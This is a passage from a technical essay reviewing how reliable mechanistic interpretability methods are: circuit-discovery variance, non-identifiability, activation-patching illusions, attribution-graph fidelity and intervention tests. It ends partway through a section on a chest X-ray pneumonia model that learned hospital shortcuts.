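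Here $x$ is a prompt, $Y$ is some measure of the output, and $e \leftarrow x'$ means that edge $e$ carries the signal it would carry on a corrupted prompt $x'$. The analyst has to choose the prompts, the corruption, the measure, what replaces the original signal, and how many edges to keep.

The analyst also chooses a search objective, the formula that scores the edges. Patching edges one at a time is slow, so many researchers use edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's signal by a gradient. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) explains that EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network. EAP uses the same gradient-times-input calculation as some saliency maps, and a variant called EAP-IG adds the averaging step from integrated gradients. Another method, ACDC, goes through the edges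 in turn and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold.

The type of ablation affects what counts as part of the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its edges only for information about position, which is the same for every text. Setting this edge to zero breaks the program, so by that test the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its signal with the one from another text preserves the position information, so by that test the edge doesn't belong. Both results are correct, because only the first test counts position information as part of the task.

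The choice of corrupted input has a similar effect. In the name task, a corrupted prompt might contain three unrelated names, or it might repeat Mary instead of John. A head that only signals that some name has occurred twice would matter in the first comparison and hardly at all in the second.

Even the order of the arithmetic can change a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are both 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

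Miller and colleagues rescored the name-mover circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. They varied whether they ablated whole heads or single edges, whether they used averages or resampled values, and whether they treated token positions separately. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven published studies and found no two the same.

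### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the combined effect of these choices on the name task in GPT-2 small. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the plan before the main run. The plan covered seven search objectives, seven ablation types, four kinds of corrupted input, four metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. Two ablation types don't use corrupted inputs, so there were 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways to ablate and 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 combinations in total. One search objective crashed, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit satisfied the size rule, so 7,561 analyses produced a result.

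A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard claim of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act's documentation duties. The claim states whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the chance that two analyses drawn at random lead to different claims. If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses lead to claim $c$, it is

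$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five of them place a behaviour in early layers, three in late layers and two in the middle. The flip rate is then $F = 1 - (20 + 6 + 2)/90$, or about 69%. Mahale calls the most common claim filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the analysts make it. Only 50% make the early-layer claim, so it is not filable even at a tolerance of 20%. If nine of the ten analysts agreed, the flip rate would be 20% and their claim would be filable at a tolerance of 10%, but not at 5%.

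The flip rate across the 7,561 real analyses was 73.2%, close to the maximum of 89% for nine possible claims. The most common claim, reached by 41.1% of the analyses, was a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was a sparse circuit in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

If analysts agreed on the metric, the flip rate would fall to 59.4%, while agreeing on any other single choice would leave it above 70%. The random sample of prompts made almost no difference to the claims.

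Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate falls to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. The table gives the rates for some sizes.

| Edges in circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
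| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The average flip rate of 27.5% understates how often smaller circuits disagree, because it includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which never disagreed with others of their size. Without these two sizes, the flip rate at equal size is about 45%. A circuit with 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the network, so it hardly narrows down which parts matter. Discovered circuits were more stable than random ones up to 200 edges but less stable from 500 to 2,000, because large random circuits touch nearly every component and so lead to the same claim.

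This is also a weakness of the filability criterion, since a random circuit of 1,000 edges would be filable at any tolerance. Requiring analysts to agree on evidence is reasonable, but their agreement doesn't show that the evidence is true.

The study covers one small model and one task, and the size rule left an unbalanced set of results. Just over half of the remaining analyses used comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed. The rule rejected almost none of the comprehensiveness analyses but 63 to 78% of those using each of the other metrics. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m.

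### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits with few edges in common may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should respond with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed sample. They ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

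The circuits differed in structure. The average overlap between two circuits from the same model ranged from almost 80% in the smallest model to about 37% in the largest. But edges found in only one condition's circuits improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as in their own. A circuit from one search also did about as well on the prompts of another search in the same band. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

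Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. Networks often have backup pathways, so a search has to select among edges that can replace each other, and small differences in the prompts can change which ones it selects.

They also checked that their method would detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those models, edges specific to one rule's circuit did not improve performance on the other rule.

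The result depends on testing only the edges that the search selected. Many researchers instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which makes an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. When Bayat Makou and colleagues applied this looser test to the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Why the two studies disagree

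Mahale checked whether phantom specialisation could explain the conflicting claims, and concluded that it couldn't. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two circuits that each got 72% of prompts right, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 60% of prompts (0.72² + 0.28²). Mahale's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was close to zero, at 0.015.

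However, many of Mahale's circuits barely work. A third have only 10 edges, and accuracy at the low end was about 51%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Two circuits that both fail at a task don't show that the model has two mechanisms for it. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model.

The search method may explain part of this difference in quality. Mahale used EAP and related methods. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, the EAP-IG circuits got 2 to 15% of prompts right in the four larger models, compared with 88 to 96% for the ACDC circuits.

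The two studies also report different measures of agreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, without a correction for chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Mahale's most accurate circuits agreed on 92% of prompts, but their kappa, which corrects for chance, was below 0.05. The good circuits in both studies therefore have similar raw agreement. The main evidence for equivalence comes from the tests of whether edges and circuits transfer between conditions, and Mahale's study has no comparable tests.

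Mahale also varied the type of ablation, while Bayat Makou and colleagues used a single type for their searches. Different ablations can define different tasks, as the compiled transformer shows, and the circuits for different tasks should differ.

To settle the question, researchers could rerun Mahale's grid and keep only the circuits that recover at least 80% of the model's accuracy. They would need to use the same prompts for every circuit, because in Mahale's design the random seed also selects the prompts. They could then check whether the edges that two circuits don't share still help on each other's prompts. Much of the functional disagreement would probably disappear, but the conflicting claims might remain, because two interchangeable circuits could still lie in different layers. An auditor would then still receive two incompatible statements about where the behaviour happens.

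### Whether there is a single right answer

If analysts disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from all the candidates.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either case.

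The researchers ran every possible circuit as a standalone network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

This ambiguity can arise in a single neuron. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. An analyst who counts everything above 0.5 as "on" reads the neuron as computing OR, while one who sets the cut-off at 1.5 reads it as computing AND. The later neurons must also make sense under the chosen reading, which rules out some readings but leaves many.

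Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as its steps would. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on an interventional test did not determine which algorithm the network used.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but many explanations remained. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

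These counts exaggerate the practical problem somewhat. A circuit with one unnecessary edge added counts as another perfect circuit, though no analyst would call it a rival theory. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so few tests could rule out a candidate. The two algorithms are a more serious problem because they describe different intermediate steps in the network's computation.

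Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may not be necessary. An engineer who wants to predict or change a behaviour can use any explanation that works for that purpose. But a claim that the model reaches its answers by one method rather than another requires evidence that rules out the other method.

### Which differences more data can remove

Some disagreement between analysts is ordinary sampling error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) distinguish this from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They calculated exact patching scores for GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean, so an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates these scores, the standard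 deviation often exceeded the mean because EAP adds approximation error to the real variation.

Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but the analyst still has to choose a cutoff for which edges to keep. Small errors can move edges near the cutoff into or out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured this effect by drawing prompts from each task's original set with replacement to create 100 new datasets, then running the search on each. Across three language models and three tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 80% for calling a circuit stable.

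Changing the search settings can change which circuit is found. For a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one setting gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared only three edges. They differed from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so their error rates are not a good reason to prefer either one.

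Wu and colleagues reduced the sampling error with a new method, CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient, while CEAP multiplies each small change by the gradient at that moment and adds the results. Suppose an edge's signal rises by 2 while the gradient is 1, then stays constant for an equally long stretch while the gradient is 3. The average gradient is 2, so EAP-IG gives 2 × 2 = 4, even though the signal didn't change while the gradient was high. CEAP gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. In their tests, CEAP's circuits were often more stable than EAP-IG's and otherwise about as stable.

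They also explain why some faithfulness scores are extreme. Miller and colleagues had found scores in the tens of thousands of percent for single prompts. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the score is 10,100%. If the differences are 3 and 4, the gap is still 1, but the score is 133%. Extreme scores therefore often come from dividing by a number close to zero and give little information about the circuit.

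Rephrasing is a harder problem, because the model itself may work differently on different sentences. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Because people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers every phrasing.

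A circuit search over mixed prompts can hide the different mechanisms a model uses for different tasks. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, addition and remembering which object was in which box. The circuit found for addition alone scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A single circuit found from the mixed data scored 0.92 and 0.70, and most of its edges came from one or the other of the two separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily have taken it for one mechanism.

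Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as asking about the first box or the eighth. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 had circuits that worked on each other's prompts, 86 had circuits that transferred in only one direction, and 7 had circuits that transferred in neither. So some differences between circuits are real, although the copying task alone might suggest that none are. Overlap between circuits was a poor predictor of transfer. Median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways and 45% for pairs that did not transfer at all. Rai and colleagues recommend grouping prompts by which edges matter for them, then searching for a circuit in each group.

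### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a mathematical guarantee. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs any search algorithm on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs would select it, and the method leaves out components on which the runs disagree. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions it does make stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ examples, where

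$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

With the default values for image classifiers, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the fraction is about 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change of one image. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes. By this formula, that requires deleting almost 99% of the examples in each run, which is possible only with a large dataset.

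On GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the name task was as accurate as the best ordinary EAP-IG circuit and had 58% fewer edges. Because the method reuses computations between runs, it took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

The results for images look even better but are harder to interpret. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, while the full network was 7% accurate. The test gives each class's circuit only images of that class, so a circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. A circuit that is right where the full network is wrong is also not faithful to the network, though it might be a useful classifier.

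The guarantee covers only changes to the examples. Two analysts who use different ablations or metrics could still obtain different certified circuits.

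## What interventions on a network prove, and where they mislead

Researchers can use a circuit to predict how changing the network will affect its output. If certain features represent the word that a model plans to put at the end of a line, replacing them with features for another word should change how the line ends. Researchers can test this, which is the strongest reason to think that circuits will fare better than heatmaps. The prompt and the rest of the network stay the same, so any change in the output must come from the replacement. If the output doesn't change as predicted, that is evidence against the circuit, even if its diagram looks sensible.

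### A planned rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

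To test this, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It also adapted the rest of the line. In a poem about boxes of books, injecting "green" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". In the carrot poem, suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line so that it led towards "habit".

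The effect appears several words later, which is good evidence that these features can steer the line's ending. But the injections don't quite reproduce the model's normal behaviour. In the books poem, injecting "green" overrode the rhyme with "delight" that the model would otherwise have kept. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

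Another experiment tested whether the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step when it correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered Sacramento. A heatmap highlighting the word "Dallas" would not have let them predict this. Some other swaps required unnaturally strong features. To make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms, the researchers had to inject the synonym features at six times their normal strength. The model never reaches such a state by itself, so its response is weaker evidence of how it normally works.

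In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the poem experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, steering had worked only at the line break. In the open models it also worked at only one position, but at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Most randomly chosen features had their largest effect there too, so an effect confined to one position is not by itself a sign of planning.

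Jacopin then cut the prompt off at the line break, so the model had to write the whole line, and injected the new word there. In one set of runs on Gemma 2, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word, but the injection did not reliably change the rhyme at the end. Last, Jacopin replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was changed, not a significant difference. This test uses no features or transcoder, so a poor choice of features can't explain the result.

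Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than these models, and Jacopin calls the finding a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems fair. One of the control experiments also supports the use of interventions. In the trained Gemma model, the best injection raised the probability of the target word almost ten-million-fold, to 0.48. In copies with random or shuffled weights, the same procedure raised it at most 99-fold from a similarly low starting probability. Guided backpropagation did much worse on a similar test, in which researchers randomised the top layers of an image classifier.

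### What happens when researchers delete pixels

Heatmap researchers also use interventions, such as the covering and blurring tests of Selvaraju et al. and Binder et al. If a heatmap is faithful, removing the image pixels it highlights most strongly should lower the classifier's score faster than removing other pixels.

Nobody can remove a pixel from an image without putting something in its place. On a chest X-ray, a black square resembles air and a pale one resembles fluid, so the classifier's score may change because of the square rather than what it hides. Retraining the classifier on images with these squares could reduce this effect, but it would produce a different classifier from the one the heatmap was meant to explain.

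Deletion can also miss pixels that matter. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and the classifier scores each lung at 0.9 and outputs the higher of the two scores. Covering either lung leaves the output at 0.9, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. Different versions of the deletion test can also disagree, as they did for Akter and colleagues' brain-scan classifiers.

Inside a language model, researchers can replace an activation with one the model produced on another prompt, which is more natural than covering part of an image with a black square. They can also predict a specific new answer, such as Sacramento, rather than only a lower score, as in a deletion test. But unnatural states and duplicate causes are also problems in language models.

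### Effects through a pathway the model doesn't use

Because a feature is a direction, researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along it. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can produce the right output for the wrong reason. Its toy example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The output equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but its value is always zero.

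Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a mixture of the first two units, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher would expect this output from patching a direction that carries $x$. But the third unit, which actually carries $x$ to the output, still has the value 1. The patch worked by switching on the second unit, which no real input does.

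Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have a chosen effect on the output, in this case making the model behave as if Mary and John had swapped places in the sentence. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the original name and how often the answer flipped. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed.

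| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the first two rows, patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, but patching the whole layer, including that direction, slightly strengthened the original preference. If the layer normally carried the order of the names along this direction, patching the whole layer should have transferred that order too. The direction in the residual stream is much more convincing, because it kept most of its effect after the researchers removed the part that later components can't read.

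Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion because they see it as a fact about how the network represents information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it can reject a good direction. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the third unit and is obviously correct. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

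By the same calculation, the connected part of the misleading direction raises the output to 2.6, so the test ranks the wrong direction above the right one. Rescaling both parts to length 1 doesn't help, because both patches then give an output of 5. This toy network is an unusually hard case for the test because it has only one output, but Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't be the only safeguard.

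They also point out that patching MLP layers flipped at most 4.2% of answers, which they regard as finding nothing. Accuracies of about 85% are common in their own work. A strict accuracy threshold would indeed have ruled out the MLP direction, but a researcher who looked only at the 46.7% figure could easily have accepted it.

Much of the disagreement is about what a successful patch has to prove. In the toy network, the patch shows that a second route to the output exists, but not that the network ever uses it. A description of how a model normally works has to establish that the model uses the route described. The two sides may not disagree much, since Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.

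The same mechanism affects attempts to locate facts. Makelov and colleagues show that a small edit to a layer's weights can change a model's answer to a factual question by activating a dormant pathway, even if that layer never stored the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

### Backup components

Removing a component can also miss a real cause. Suppose two attention heads each supply the correct name, and the model needs only one of them. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so an analyst who tests heads one at a time concludes that neither matters. The backup name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit behave much like this.

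Researchers call this compensation the hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a case of overdetermination, in which several causes would each be enough to produce the result. So a faithful circuit may not be the only mechanism behind a behaviour. Someone could remove the whole circuit for a harmful behaviour and find that the model still does it.

One remedy is to remove several components at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Even Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, applied only to the 26 heads in their circuit, covers about 67 million subsets. Researchers can only test a sample, or use what they know about the circuit to choose the combinations most likely to reveal a backup.

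### Alignments that can fit a random network

In causal abstraction, researchers describe a network's mechanism as an algorithm and test whether the network and the algorithm respond to interventions in the same way. For the name task, the algorithm might have a variable that records which name appears twice. The researchers need an alignment, a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back.

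The analyst translates the activations from two prompts, replaces the variable's value from the first prompt with its value from the second, translates the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. The output should match what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement. The share of outputs that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. Wu and colleagues note that at 100% the algorithm is a faithful explanation under the interventions performed.

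That conclusion depends on the alignment being simple. If the alignment can be any function, it can carry out the algorithm itself. A random network usually gives different prompts different activations, so the alignment could contain a table of the variable's correct value for each prompt. When translating a value back into an activation, it could choose whichever activation makes the later layers produce the predicted answer. The network would then pass the test on those swaps without computing the variable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues as showing that causal abstraction methods can produce explanations for random networks.

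An analyst can reduce this risk by restricting the alignment. Distributed alignment search, for instance, allows only a rotation of the activation space, which can't store a lookup table. This makes a good fit more informative, provided that the network represents the variable that simply. If it doesn't, the search will miss a mechanism that exists.

Restricting alignments to simple ones is not enough to prevent the problem that Makelov and colleagues found, because a single direction is about as simple as an alignment can be. Testing on new prompts wouldn't have exposed the problem, since they measured the 46.7% on prompts held out of training. Patching the whole layer, a different kind of intervention, did expose it. An algorithm has much better support if it predicts the results of interventions other than the swaps used to find the alignment.

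### How closely an attribution graph matches the model

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so even a correct reading of the graph may be wrong about the original model. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model, run without corrections, chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. The researchers excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

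Adding the error nodes for a prompt back into the replacement model makes its output on that prompt identical to the original model's. This would happen however poor the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same steps.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features that people can interpret. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than errors. In one example graph the scores were 0.61 and 0.80, so 39% of the influence started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report in *CLT-Forge* about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness with open transcoders on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter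 Llama model. Neither score shows whether the features interact as they do in the original model.

The Anthropic researchers tested that separately by intervening on the original model. When they removed a feature, the graph's estimate of its influence on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in roughly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Graphs therefore seem fairly reliable for neighbouring steps and much less so for long chains.

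Some results that appear to confirm the graph are guaranteed by the method. Lindsey and colleagues usually hold part of the network at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. They also typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Coverage can be worst on the prompts that matter most for safety. In one example, a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled text, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They think this happened because the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text.

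Changing the model causes a similar loss. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) edited a single fact in Gemma-2-2B, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so monitoring only completeness might have missed the damage. On prompts about related but unedited facts, neither score changed much.

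### Why a transcoder may skip steps

Training may also push a transcoder towards the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues this about the cross-layer type that Anthropic uses, in which a feature can write to several later layers. In a toy network with a known circuit, the transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts.

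Suppose a network's first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer computes whether both are true. A faithful account needs features for both layers. But a cross-layer transcoder could learn early features for particular combinations of the four inputs that write the final answer directly. Its outputs would be correct, but its graph would omit the second step.

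The sparsity penalty helps explain why training might produce this. For each active feature, the penalty grows with the length of the vector formed by joining everything the feature writes across layers. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length √2, or about 1.41. If two separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 2. As long as the penalty is roughly proportional to length, it is about 30% lower for the single feature.

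*Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that a simpler graph can be unfaithful to the model. For a prompt about capital cities, a graph from single-layer transcoders had a path through seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph did not. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it.

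It is hard to say how common this is in large models, because nobody knows their true circuits. The problem matters most for claims about how a model reached its answer, such as whether it calculated a result or recalled a memorised one. A step missing from the graph is weak evidence that the model skipped it.

### Tests in the original model

The most direct way to address doubts about replacement models is to intervene in the original model and compare the result with other interventions of the same size. Friedman and Song did this with the features that their edits had affected. Activating the top 5% of the features that appeared after an edit raised the score of the new answer by 9.98 points, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen only for their influence in the graph. The two sets were about equally good at suppressing the old answer, reducing its score by 42.4 and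 41.3 points. Without the comparison, the 42.4-point reduction would have looked like strong support for their method of choosing features.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used similar controls on circuits in GPT-2 small. A program trained by reinforcement learning found circuits for seven behaviours that it had not seen in training. Removing each circuit from the full model practically eliminated the behaviour, while random circuits of the same size were completely unfaithful. The program also found most of the components that earlier researchers had identified, such as 11 of the 12 for matching verbs to their subjects.

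These controls are useful but not very demanding. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and removing that many influential connections might disrupt other behaviours too. Khadka's program also started from the 3,000 edges that an attribution method had ranked highest for the behaviour. Random circuits drawn from those 3,000 would be a tougher comparison than random circuits drawn from the whole network.

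Human judgement needs controls too when the output is hard to score. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced circuits in an image generator and had annotators label the effects of ten interventions without knowing which images had been altered. They chose graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, rather than picking them afterwards because an intervention had worked. These precautions guard well against seeing what one hopes to see, a frequent problem with heatmaps.

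Formal hypothesis tests go further because the analyst specifies in advance what result would count against a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends. One possible test checks whether a circuit performs as well as the full model. If it does, each should get the higher score on about half of the prompts. If the full model scores higher on 80 of 100 independent prompts, the analyst should reject the claim that they perform equally well, because the probability of a result at least that lopsided in the full model's favour would be less than one in a billion if the claim were true.

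If the full model outperforms the circuit on 52 prompts, the circuit passes the test, but a different circuit might pass too. Testing more prompts would reduce the role of chance but might not distinguish the two circuits. In Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks, two different algorithms each passed an interventional test perfectly. To choose between such candidates, a researcher has to find an intervention for which they predict different results.

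## Faults that explanations fail to reveal

Interventions on a circuit test a mechanism that somebody has already proposed. Developers often hope that explanations will also reveal faults that nobody has thought of. Radiology is a good test of this hope because its models are known to learn shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the disease.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

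In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a CheXNet-type network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH Clinical Center (the source of CheXNet's data). Its area under the ROC curve for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

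Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Pooling the two raised the score because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other X-rays did. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, should have an area under the curve of about

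$$\frac{1 + 0.91 - 0.20}{2} \approx 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test set and got 0.861.

To test whether networks exploit this difference, they sampled groups of 20,000 patients with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Score at the training hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
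| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
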